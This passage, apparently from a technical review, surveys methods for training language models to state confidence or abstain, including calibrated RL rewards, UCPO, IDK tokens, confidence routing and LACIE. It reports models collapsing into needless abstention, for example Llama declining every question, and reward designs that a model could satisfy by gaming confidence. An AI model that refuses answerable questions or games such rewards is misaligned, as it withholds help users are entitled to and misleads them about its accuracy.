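Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 17,000 mathematics problems.

The researchers first put the threshold in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks. Each training problem came with a random threshold between 0 and 1, which set the model's reward. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the trained model declined about equally often whatever the threshold. It declined too often at a threshold of 0, where it should have answered everything, and still gave wrong answers at a threshold of 1. The researchers attribute this to the noise that random thresholds add to training. They trained only one small model for 60 steps, so models might still be able to learn to follow a stated threshold, but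 ordinary reinforcement learning evidently doesn't guarantee it.

In the approach that worked, the model states its confidence and a simple rule applies the user's threshold $t$ to decide whether to answer. Wu and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t - 1$ for abstaining, then average the reward over thresholds with equal weight. This gives the same total as the weighted average above. They also tried putting more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, which turns the reward into a form of the logarithmic score.

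A third method takes the confidence from the critic, a second network that predicts the reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm in most of these experiments, already trains a critic. The critic learns by reducing its squared error, so with a correctness reward it learns the probability that the answer is right.

The table shows the results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The last column is the model's average confidence in its right answers divided by its average confidence in its wrong ones. It is calculated from the researchers' main measure, the logarithm of this ratio.

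| | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Confidence, right ÷ wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 1.1 |
| Correctness reward only | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| All thresholds, equal weight | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 2.2 |
| More weight near 0 and 1 | 36.4% | 0.85 | 0.17 | 3.0 |
| PPO critic | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked for confidence | 54.4% | 0.70 | 0.43 | 1.1 |
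| GPT-5, asked for confidence | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 1.2 |

Training on all thresholds didn't reduce accuracy, and the small model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the confidence of two leading models from 2025 did. With a cut-off of 50%, the equal-weight version either answered correctly or withheld a wrong answer on 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for GPT-5. A user would still get more correct answers from GPT-5, because most of the small model's score came from withholding wrong ones.

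The critic did well and added no overhead, so the new reward may not explain the whole improvement. The critic was weaker on unfamiliar questions. After training on mathematics alone, its calibration error on SimpleQA was 0.67, compared with 0.46 for the equal-weight version's stated confidence. Both errors are large for models that answered only 3% and 6% of the questions correctly.

If the model abstains on a whole solution, the user loses the correct steps too, so Wu and colleagues also trained the model to give a confidence for each step. The user sees the full solution, with steps marked as uncertain if their confidence is below the threshold. The training data can be used to check only the final answer, so the step confidences have to be combined into one number that the reward can score.

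Multiplying the step confidences together hides overconfidence. Ten steps at 80% each give about 11%, which is suitably low for a wrong solution even though 80% may be far too high for the faulty step. Using the lowest step confidence instead pushes the model to find the weakest step. When GPT-5 graded the individual steps, training with the lowest confidence gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the product and 0.62 before training.

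The critic couldn't be used for this. It predicts whether the final answer will be right, so its estimate fell when the model identified a contradiction rather than at the earlier step that caused it.

### How a fixed reward for abstaining goes wrong

Many developers use a simpler reward that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed value $r$ in between for abstaining. In theory, this is equivalent to the threshold reward. Subtracting $r$ from each value and dividing by $1 - r$ gives 1 for a right answer, $-r/(1-r)$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the model should answer when its chance of being right is above $r$.

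In practice, the results can be extreme. *UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, ICML 2026) traces the problem to the way GRPO compares each response with its group's average. An abstention's effect on training therefore depends on the other responses in its group.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.5, and training compares each response's reward with the average for its group of eight. If six responses to an easy question are right, one is wrong and one abstains, the average is 0.81, so training discourages the abstention. If seven responses to a hard question are wrong and one abstains, the average is 0.06, so training encourages only the abstention.

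Each of these adjustments makes sense for its own question, but they all change the same model, which causes problems when one kind of question dominates. If the model gets most questions right, training keeps making abstention less likely, and the model also starts answering the few questions it should decline. If it gets most questions wrong, training keeps making abstention more likely. The model then attempts fewer questions and produces fewer right answers for training to reinforce, so it has less chance to improve and eventually declines everything.

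A higher reward for abstaining brings on this collapse sooner. Suppose the reward is 0.8 and a group contains one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions. The average reward is 0.525. The right answer exceeds it by 0.475 and the four abstentions exceed it by a total of 1.1, so training reinforces abstaining more than twice as strongly as the right answer.

Zeng and colleagues found that no single fixed reward for abstaining suited both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B when they trained the models on mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B, which was already good at mathematics, hardly ever abstained. Llama 3.1 8B, which got only 19% of the test problems right at the start, reached 100% abstention during training when the reward was 0.5 or higher.

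Their method, UCPO, keeps abstentions out of the comparison between right and wrong answers. It encourages each abstention by a multiple $\gamma$ of the encouragement for a right answer, and recalculates $\gamma$ for every group:

$$\gamma = \frac{P_w}{P_u + P_w}\,(1 - P_u) - \frac{P_r}{P_r + P_w}\,P_u$$

$P_r$, $P_w$ and $P_u$ are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the group. With four right answers, three wrong ones and one abstention, $\gamma$ is about 0.58, so training favours abstaining. With one right answer, one wrong one and six abstentions, $\gamma$ is about −0.34, so training discourages further abstention. UCPO skips groups that have no right answers or no wrong answers.

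The table gives averages over five sets of mathematics problems and two multiple-choice sets. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right. F1 also accounts for how many questions the model answers correctly overall, so needless abstention lowers the score.

| | Mathematics: precision | Mathematics: F1 | Multiple choice: precision | Multiple choice: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, correctness reward | 75.6 | 75.1 | 73.5 | 73.0 |
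| Qwen3-8B, 0.5 for abstaining | 76.7 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, UCPO | 79.6 | 75.9 | 79.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, correctness reward | 20.1 | 20.1 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0.5 for abstaining | 24.9 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UCPO | 28.5 | 22.7 | 58.6 | 43.1 |

UCPO gave the highest precision throughout and prevented Llama's collapse in mathematics. On multiple-choice questions, its F1 was lower than with the correctness reward alone. Zeng and colleagues suggest this is partly because a guess among four options is often right by luck, and abstaining gives up those points. Without the adjustable multiple, Llama declined about 80% of questions in both subjects.

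UCPO gives up a threshold defined by the chance of being right. By its formula, the push towards or away from abstaining vanishes at a certain rate of abstention, which varies with how often the model gets the question right. That rate is 29% for a question the model gets right in 80% of its attempts and 62% for one it gets right in 20%. A user who sees an abstention therefore can't conclude that the answer's chance of being right fell below a known level, and a developer who knows how harmful errors are can't set the method to match.

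### Questions that have no answer

A model that learns to decline what it doesn't know will also decline many questions that have no answer. An and colleagues used their version of R-Tuning to train Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B only on TriviaQA, whose questions all have answers. On three sets of unanswerable questions, Llama then declined 92% to 98% and Qwen declined 68% to 83%. But if a question is unanswerable because the user forgot to define $y$, "I don't know" is unhelpful because it doesn't tell them what is missing.

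Liang and colleagues therefore reward a model for explaining what is missing. On an unanswerable question, their model Abstain-R1 receives 0.3 for writing "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a small verifier model judges that its explanation matches a reference. On an answerable question, it receives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining. Every response can also receive a separate point for correct formatting.

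These rewards discourage abstaining when a question has an answer that the model doesn't know. A wrong guess loses no points and abstaining loses one, so the model has even more reason to guess than on an ordinary benchmark. Abstaining earns a higher expected reward only if the question itself is probably faulty. If the model has no chance of finding an answer but would certainly explain the fault correctly, it should abstain when the question is more than 50% likely to be unanswerable. If it can't explain the fault, the threshold rises to 77%.

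The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples with reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3, then trained it with GRPO on a mixture in which about 30% of the questions were unanswerable. Their test set draws mostly on AbstentionBench, a large collection of questions for testing abstention. A stronger model, o4-mini, judged the explanations.

| | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined and explained |
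|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Abstain-R1, no penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Abstain-R1, no unanswerable training questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

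Abstain-R1 declined more of the unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, and explained more of them correctly. Without the penalty for needless abstention, it declined 36% of the answerable questions and its accuracy fell by 11 points. Putting five examples in the prompt, without any training, produced most of the improvement on unanswerable questions, so the small model could already recognise many faulty questions but did not usually flag them.

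Training raised Abstain-R1's accuracy on answerable questions from 48.8% to 57.2%, which Liang and colleagues describe as preserving performance. A version trained without unanswerable questions reached 67.5%, so including them lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Abstain-R1 declined a fifth of the answerable questions, while the other version declined almost none.

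## Control codes and special tokens for uncertainty

Besides writing a number or declining to answer, a model can show doubt through special tokens, which researchers have used in two ways. A control code is a token placed in the input to set how confident the output sounds. It contains no information about whether the answer is right, so a person or another program has to choose it. An uncertainty token is one that the model itself produces to report doubt or confidence.

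Control codes for language models go back to a 2019 model from Salesforce. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, put a code at the start of each training text to show where it came from, such as Wikipedia, a horror forum or a site with product reviews. An ordinary language model learns the probability $p(x)$ of a text $x$. CTRL learns the probability given a code $c$:

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

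Given the prompt "A knife", the language model CTRL writes a frightening scene under the Horror code and a satisfied customer's review under the Reviews code. Another code can set the review's rating, and the model writes an opinion to match, with no experience of the product. Similarly, a confidence code makes the model write with the specified level of confidence, whether or not it knows the answer.

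### A chatbot that hedges on command

*Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) used control codes to match a chatbot's expressed confidence to its accuracy. The chatbot, Facebook's 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot, answered TriviaQA questions from memory.

The researchers first had people label the chatbot's replies. One label recorded how confident a reply sounded: DK if it admitted not knowing, LO if it expressed doubt, and HI if it was confident. Another recorded correctness in four grades, which the researchers later merged into right and wrong. Replies that ignored the question got a separate class. On a set of 2,000 replies, all three annotators agreed about correctness 94% of the time but about confidence only 44% of the time. DK and LO were hard to tell apart, partly because the chatbot had to write at least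 20 tokens and so couldn't stop at "I don't know".

BlenderBot got only 4.8% of the test questions right. It sounded confident in 29% of its answers, and just 14% of those were right.

The remedy has two trained parts. The first, the calibrator, is a small network that estimates the probability that the chatbot's reply is right from the chatbot's hidden states for the question and the reply. It was trained on 50,000 replies, which a program graded by checking whether each contained an accepted answer.

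The calibrator's ECE was 0.018, but always predicting 4.8% would do about as well, so the logarithmic score is more informative. The constant prediction would score about 0.193, and the calibrator scored 0.165. A version given only the question scored 0.180, which is nearly half of the improvement. BERT, a separate language model given the text but not the chatbot's hidden states, scored 0.164. The calibrator therefore seems to have learned to recognize hard questions and doubtful answers, and may not have used any information found only in the chatbot's hidden states.

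The second part is a copy of the chatbot that rewrites replies in a chosen tone. Mielke and colleagues trained it in two stages:

1. The model received 25,000 questions, each with a code for how confident the original reply had sounded, and learned to produce that reply. A classifier supplied the codes, and the researchers kept only correct replies. The model learned to follow the codes, but changing the code often changed the answer too. With the HI code, only 57% of the chatbot's right answers stayed right.
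2. The model then received the question, the original reply, a confidence code and a second code, SAME or DIFF. SAME meant that the original reply and the first-stage model's reply were both right, and DIFF meant that only one was. The researchers discarded pairs in which both were wrong. At run time the code is always SAME, and 88% of right answers then stayed right under HI.

The training examples for SAME contain only right answers, but about 95% of the replies at run time are wrong. The code therefore preserves wrong answers less reliably. For example, when asked how many von Trapp children there are in *The Sound of Music*, the chatbot replied with a remark about the novelist James Fenimore Cooper. The rewritten versions said there were eight children, a different wrong answer.

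A rule chooses the control code based on the calibrator's probability. Mielke and colleagues searched for the probability thresholds that made confident answers most accurate on 1,000 questions. The best rule used HI when the probability was above 37.5% and LO otherwise, so it never used DK.

In one of the researchers' examples, BlenderBot was asked what type of animal a garron is. A garron is a small horse, but BlenderBot replied that it was a lizard native to the Americas. The calibrator evidently gave this answer at most a 37.5% chance of being right, so the rule chose LO. The rewriting model then received the question, the lizard reply, LO and SAME. It answered, "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of lizard", and added without any hedge that Garron is also a town in France. The pipeline correctly marked the old claim as doubtful but introduced a new one that no calibrator had checked.

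The table shows the results on the 3,793 remaining test questions. The counts come from the annotators' labels.

| | Original chatbot | Calibrator and codes |
|---|---|---|
| Confident replies | 1,062 | 72 |
| Share of confident replies that were right | 13.7% | 38.9% |
| Confident replies that were wrong | about 917 | 44 |
| Share of all replies that were right | 4.8% | 5.1% |

Confident replies became nearly three times as accurate, mainly because the chatbot gave far fewer of them. It also hedged most of its right answers, and only 28 of about 193 sounded confident. The experiment shows that codes can control tone, but it is a poor test of how finely they can match tone to accuracy, because hedging almost everything is close to the best policy for such a weak chatbot.

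### A token for "I don't know"

An uncertainty token removes the need for a separate calibrator. In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) added an IDK token to the vocabularies of several pre-trained models, then continued their pre-training with a modified loss. The method needs no graded questions, because the next token in any ordinary text serves as the correct answer.

In normal pre-training, the target at each position is 100% on the token that comes next. Cohen and colleagues move a share $\lambda$ of the target to the IDK token whenever the model's top prediction is wrong:

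$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\lambda)\log p(\text{right token}) - \lambda \log p(\text{IDK})$$
$$\lambda = \Pi\left(1 - \frac{p(\text{right token})}{\max_i p(i)}\right)$$

The maximum is the probability of the model's top prediction, and $\Pi$ is a cap on $\lambda$, set at 0.5. Suppose a text reads "Paris is the capital of France", and after "of" the model gives "Germany" a probability of 50% and "France" 20%. Then $\lambda$ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2/0.5) = 0.3, so the target is 70% "France" and 30% IDK. If "France" had been the top prediction, $\lambda$ would be zero, and the loss would be the ordinary one plus a penalty for any probability on IDK.

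The cap keeps IDK's share of any single target from exceeding the right token's, but IDK can still become the model's top prediction when the right token varies among texts that the model can't tell apart. For example, if four such texts each have a different next token and $\lambda$ is 0.4 for all of them, each right token gets 60% of the target in one text and none in the other three, an average of 15%, while IDK gets 40% in all four.

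$\lambda$ measures how far the right token's probability falls below the top token's, although Cohen and colleagues call it an uncertainty factor. If the model gives a wrong token 90% probability and the right one 1%, $\lambda$ is about 0.49. If it spreads its probability widely, with 11% on the top token and 10% on the right one, $\lambda$ is under 0.05. The loss therefore has the most effect on confident mistakes and little effect where the model was already visibly unsure.

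The main test used Mistral 7B, trained on a billion tokens from The Pile, a public collection of text. GPT-4 turned questions into sentences for the model to complete. In the table below, recall is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.

| | TriviaQA: precision | TriviaQA: recall | PopQA: precision | PopQA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.0% | 52.0% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
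| Threshold on token probability | 70.4% | 41.1% | 64.6% | 20.6% |
| Agreement in meaning among samples | 68.5% | 52.5% | 68.7% | 20.4% |
| IDK token | 72.5% | 52.0% | 78.1% | 20.5% |

On TriviaQA, the model's total number of right answers did not fall, while its wrong answers fell from 48% of questions to about 20%. On PopQA's more obscure questions, wrong answers fell from 64.5% to about 6%, but the model also lost two-fifths of its right answers. Cohen and colleagues describe the drop in recall as small, which fits TriviaQA better than PopQA. A copy of Mistral trained on the same text with the ordinary loss hardly changed, so the improvement came from the new loss. Comparing several samples gave results close to those of the IDK token on TriviaQA, but took more computation.

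Without the cap and the penalty, models learned to predict the new IDK token almost everywhere. The two smallest models, with 70 million and 160 million weights, failed to train even with both. Their initial probability for the token was so low that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss enormous.

The token also marks single words rather than claims. It appears so often in longer texts that the researchers ignored it when they tested the model on writing summaries, where quality fell slightly. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), a newer fine-tuning study, tested two models with its own IDK token. Both were more accurate when the token was left out of the training responses and the rest of the method stayed the same.

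### Passing hard questions to a stronger model

In *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025) have the model answer and then add a token for "confident" or "unconfident", whereas the IDK token replaces the answer. Their method, Self-REF, uses ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own graded answers, with the confident token added to right answers and the unconfident token to wrong ones.

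As in CalibSFT, the loss leaves out the text of wrong answers so that the model doesn't learn to repeat them. Including that text in the loss made the results worse.

The confidence score is the confident token's share of the two tokens' combined probability, as in CREDO. The researchers also keep only a proportion $\alpha$ of the wrong answers in training, which biases the score. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right should get a score of $p / (p + \alpha(1-p))$. If training uses half of the wrong answers, an answer with a 50% chance of being right gets 67%. This doesn't change the ranking of the answers by score, which is what matters for deciding which questions to pass on.

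In the main experiment, a small model answered each question and passed it to Llama 3 70B if the score was below a threshold. The table shows the share of questions the small model had to pass on for the whole system to match the accuracy of the large model alone.

| | MMLU | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, confidence stated as a number, no training | 100% | 75% | 92% | 100% |
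| Llama 3 8B, answer probability after fine-tuning | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B, Self-REF | 39% | 49% | 65% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B, Self-REF | 70% | 50% | 75% | 70% |

On MMLU, the system with Llama 3 8B matched the large model while sending it 39% of the questions, and took about half as long per token. The comparison somewhat favours the small model, which had trained on questions from the same dataset when the large model had not. But fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the result, because using the fine-tuned model's answer probabilities to decide which questions to send meant sending 90% of them. Chuang and colleagues also trained Llama on OpenBookQA and tested it on MMLU, where it had to send 70% of the questions to the large model.

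The token also helped on multiple-choice questions with no correct option, which the training had not covered. The researchers removed the correct choice from half of the questions, and Self-REF's score was better than the other signals at identifying those questions.

The study's calibration figures are harder to trust. On GSM8K, Llama with Self-REF has an ECE of 0.019 and a Brier score of 0.400. Under the usual definitions, a model with an ECE that low could hardly have a Brier score above about 0.27, so at least one figure must use another definition or contain an error. The routing results don't depend on these figures.

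They leave open whether the token has learned only which topics are hard. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that studies of passing questions between models have not compared their signals with what can be learned from the question's text alone. A token that tracked only topic difficulty might still avoid many calls to the larger model.

A model's written confidence can also be used to choose which questions to pass to a stronger model. Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.7-Flash as the stronger model, and set the confidence threshold so that accuracy would fall by at most 2% compared with passing on every question. A model trained with DCPO had to pass on 82.9% of the questions. Adding their preliminary stage, CalibSFT, reduced this to 33.3%.

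### Signalling during reasoning or after the answer

A token that the model produces after its answer cannot change the reasoning behind that answer. In April 2026, *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* compared a signal given after the answer with one given during reasoning. Both experiments used reinforcement learning on Llama models with eight billion parameters.

For the signal after the answer, the model wrote a confidence between 0 and 1 and received the RLCR reward. For the signal during reasoning, the model learned to write the marker "uncertain" whenever a step seemed unreliable. The reward depended on the final answer and on whether the marker appeared anywhere in the response:

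| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 5 | −2 |
| Marker | 3.5 | 0 |

If writing the marker doesn't change the answer, then under these values an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns an average reward of $3.5p$ with the marker and $5p - 2(1-p) = 7p - 2$ without it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher average reward when $p$ is below 4/7, or about 57%. A small extra penalty discourages the model from using the marker more than twice.

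Training on written confidence lowered ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with a confidence above 70% fell from 89% to 4%. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because, for a trained model with 27.4% accuracy on 500 questions, the paper gives an ECE of 0.036 in one comparison and 0.133 in another.

After training, the model used the marker far more often on wrong answers, but also on right ones. Based on the paper's averages over six question sets, the untrained model, when prompted to use the marker, did so in 46% of its wrong responses and 3% of its right ones. After training, the figures were 82% and 36%. In one false alarm, the model correctly answered that England last won the World Cup in 1966, then marked itself uncertain because England had not won since.

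Accuracy on these sets rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the model had also learned to finish its responses. Only 59% of its responses had a final answer line before training, and almost all did afterwards.

The marker's advantage is that it shows where in an answer the model is uncertain. When asked where the founder of the National Woman's Party was born, the trained model correctly identified Alice Paul, then wrote the marker where it couldn't recall her birthplace. A program could then look up just her birthplace, whereas a low confidence score at the end of the answer would not have shown which step had failed.

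The researchers tested both signals as triggers for looking up documents, on 500 questions from each of five sets. They paired the marker with a probe that read the model's hidden states where the marker first appeared and determined whether a search was worthwhile.

| | Exactly right | Questions with a search |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, never searches | 25.9% | 0% |
| Untrained model, always searches | 28.4% | 100% |
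| Untrained model, written confidence | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| Untrained model, marker | 20.5% | 3.5% |
| Trained written confidence | 41.6% | 48.1% |
| Trained marker | 40.9% | 61.4% |

Written confidence did slightly better with fewer searches, so the marker's earlier warning brought no overall benefit in this test. An early signal had little chance to help because each question allowed only one search, after which the model answered again from the start. The table also lacks a trained model that never searches, so some of the improvement over the untrained model may come from better answering rather than better timing of searches.

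The hidden-state analysis compared each trained model with its original, position by position, and showed a clearer difference between confidence training and marker training. Confidence training mainly changed the predictions for the digits of the confidence score and had little effect on the surrounding text, while marker training also changed the predictions for the tokens around the marker.

They then used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs in their hidden states, with 1 meaning the same arrangement. CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer after training with written confidence, but fell steadily in the later layers after training with the marker. Both kinds of training changed the weights by similar amounts and in similar parts of the network. They conclude that confidence training makes better use of a signal the model already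 had, while marker training builds a new internal state.

For confidence training, however, CKA shows only that the arrangement of hidden states stayed the same, not that it encoded correctness. In a further test, replacing the hidden state at a single confidence digit had almost no effect, while replacing it at a random point in the reasoning had more. This suggests that the model computes its confidence over the whole response and only states it at the end. The researchers consider this result suggestive because each replacement altered only one position.

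### Run-time needs, errors and overrides

The designs need different things when they answer a question.

| | Needed at run time | What sets the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence codes | Chatbot, calibrator and rewriting model | The calibrator, through a rule |
| IDK token | One model | The model |
| Self-REF | One model and its token probabilities, plus a larger model for routing | The model, with an operator's threshold |
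| Written confidence | One model | The model |
| Marker during reasoning | One model, plus a probe if it triggers searches | The model |

Control codes require the most computation, because the system writes every answer twice. But a developer can replace the calibrator without retraining the rewriting model, and choose the tone for each use.

That separation also means the rewriting model doesn't correct the calibrator's mistakes. Mielke and colleagues list the 28 test replies that the calibrator gave more than a 50% chance of being right. Their average probability was 61%, but only 14 were right. The calibrator gave a 73% chance to the reply that Darth Vader's son is Anakin Skywalker, who is Darth Vader. The rule turns such a reply into a confident one. Even a perfect calibrator would not prevent all confident errors under this rule, since an answer with a 40% chance of being right gets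 the HI code.

Overconfidence and underconfidence have different consequences in Self-REF. In one of Chuang and colleagues' examples, the small model gave a wrong answer about a computer's clock cycles and marked it confident, so the user would have received that answer even though the larger model would have answered correctly. In another, the small model marked a correct answer about English history as unconfident, which only led to an unnecessary call to the larger model.

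Anyone who controls a confidence code can make a wrong answer sound confident. When Mielke and colleagues applied the high-confidence code, HI, to every question, 96.5% of the replies sounded confident, and only 7.9% of those were right. In the *Sound of Music* example, HI removed the hedge and added names for the children, including Johnny Depp. The researchers present this control as useful, for example in casual conversation, where a silly mistake might be funny.

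An operator can similarly override tokens that the model produces. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to begin each response with a token for either refusing or responding. The operator sets a threshold, and the model refuses only if the refusal token's probability exceeds it. The operator can therefore change how often the model refuses without retraining it, and can do this separately for five kinds of refusal by using a different token for each.

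In their example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. With a low threshold, the model produces the refusal token and explains that H. G. Wells wrote the book. With a high threshold, it states that Orwell wrote it in 1952. The model's estimate of whether it should refuse is the same in both cases, but the second response gives the user no sign of it. An operator could likewise block the IDK token, as Cohen and colleagues did for summaries, and the model would produce its next most likely word instead.

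## Training a speaker against a listener

People judge an answer by its tone, detail and hedging as well as by any confidence it states. The review *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people hear an unhedged statement as a confident one. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises experiments with 301 participants in which longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

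Mielke and colleagues' DK, LO and HI codes divided tone into three classes that people first had to label. Another approach uses a listener's reaction as the training signal. One model, the speaker, answers a question, and a second, the listener, reads the answer and decides whether to accept it or estimates how likely it is to be right. Training favours answers that lead the listener to a correct conclusion. Anything in the text that sways the listener can signal confidence, including cues that nobody labelled.

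### How LACIE ranks answers

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained models with a listener that accepts or rejects each answer. The name stands for listener-aware calibration for implicit and explicit confidence. Explicit confidence is a statement such as "I'm very sure". Implicit confidence comes from an authoritative tone, extra facts or a backstory, such as a made-up memory of seeing a film in the cinema. Models without this training often invented such backstories.

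The method has five steps:

1. The speaker, Mistral 7B, answers each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions ten times, with an instruction to express its confidence. A follow-up prompt extracts the short answer from each response, and a program checks it against the answer key.
2. A program replaces the short answer in the response with a placeholder. The researchers also told the listener to ignore its own knowledge, but that instruction alone didn't work well.
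3. The listener, another copy of Mistral 7B, reads what is left of the response without seeing the answer key, and gives a probability of accepting it. A probability above 0.66, the median in the training data, counts as acceptance.
4. The researchers rank responses to the same question by whether they were right and whether the listener accepted them.
5. They train the speaker on the resulting preferences, about 14,000 pairs, using DPO.

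Suppose the question is in which month Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Four responses might rank as follows:

| Response | Grade | Listener | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was December. I'm certain." | Right | Accepts | Best |
| "November? I really don't know." | Wrong | Rejects | Best |
| "Maybe December, but I'm guessing." | Right | Rejects | Middle |
| "It was November. I remember it from school." | Wrong | Accepts | Worst |

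The top two responses tie, so there are five preference pairs instead of six. Ranking a confident error below a needlessly hedged right answer makes the trained model cautious.

The ranking places a rejected wrong answer as high as an accepted right one, so a model could satisfy it perfectly without ever being right. Rewards that score confidence alone have a similar loophole. The trained models didn't exploit it. Their accuracy on the questions they answered was generally comparable to the original models' accuracy, but they answered fewer questions.

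### LACIE with a simulated listener

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained three speakers: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. The training responses for all three came from Mistral 7B. Their "truthful" baseline also used DPO but ranked right answers above wrong ones, ignoring the listener.

The table shows results on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions. AUROC and ECE use the listener's probability of accepting each response as the confidence. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right.

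| | AUROC | ECE | Precision | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 0.54 | 0.15 | 56% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B, truthful | 0.58 | 0.16 | 63% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B, LACIE | 0.74 | 0.12 | 69% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 0.57 | 0.19 | 55% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B, truthful | 0.63 | 0.24 | 63% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B, LACIE | 0.72 | 0.12 | 70% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B, original | 0.53 | 0.27 | 58% | 13% |
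| Llama 3 70B, truthful | 0.65 | 0.21 | 78% | 12% |
| Llama 3 70B, LACIE | 0.80 | 0.14 | 84% | 33% |

The original models' right and wrong answers sounded about equally confident, so the listener's AUROC was close to chance. LACIE raised it by 21 points on average, 13 more than the truthful baseline did. The ECE figures leave out abstentions and give every bin the same weight, so they aren't comparable with those from most other studies.

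The trained models declined to answer a quarter to a third of the questions, although no training example contained an abstention. The original model was much less accurate on the declined questions than on the rest, so the abstentions were mostly appropriate.

LACIE's advantage over the truthful baseline was less consistent in the chat versions of the same models. With the chat version of Llama 3 8B, the two methods had almost the same AUROC (0.72 for LACIE and 0.71 for the baseline) and the same precision (70%). LACIE still had higher recall (83% compared with 56%), so the listener accepted more of the right answers.

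Training also changed how the model answered. In 100 answers that the researchers labelled by hand, the trained Mistral 7B hedged more, particularly when it was wrong, and added more detail when it was right. It also became rather blunt. When asked for the month of the Pearl Harbor attack, it stated 100% confidence and explained, "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The researchers warn that people may not enjoy working with such a model.

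### LACIE with human listeners

Five people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then took the listener's place. They played a trivia game in which they accepted or rejected each answer a teammate gave. The answers came from the original and the trained Mistral 7B, which had both been given the same 100 questions. The researchers excluded cases in which a participant already knew the answer.

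| | Original Mistral 7B | LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right and rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong and accepted | 32 | 17 |
| All other rejected responses | 10 | 24 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model and almost as many right ones. The share of accepted answers that were right rose from 49% to 64%. Since the trained model declined a quarter of the questions in the automatic test, refusals probably account for some of this improvement and better hedging for the rest. The study left out the truthful baseline, so it doesn't show how much the listener added to training on correctness alone.

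The researchers also tested Mistral 7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They had trained the model only on TriviaQA. Judge models rated 27% of the original model's answers as truthful, compared with 39% after truthful training and 55% after LACIE. TruthfulQA counts a refusal as truthful but uninformative, and the share of informative answers fell from 99% to 90%. Refusals can therefore explain at most about a third of LACIE's 28-point gain over the original model.

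### Calibrating a reader's forecasts

LACIE treats each response as a single claim to accept or reject, but a paragraph contains many claims, and a reader may need only one. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines calibration by what the reader can predict after reading.

In their example, a model writes a note about a patient, and a doctor later has to decide which condition the patient has. Let $z$ be the note, $x$ the doctor's question and $f(x,z)$ the doctor's forecast, which gives a probability to each possible answer. The model is linguistically calibrated for this reader if the forecasts are calibrated. In the simplest version,

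$$\Pr\bigl(Y = \hat{y} \mid f(x,z)_{\hat{y}} = \beta\bigr) = \beta \quad \text{for every } \beta,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the answer the reader thinks most likely and $Y$ is the true answer. This is ordinary calibration, applied to the doctor's confidence instead of the model's.

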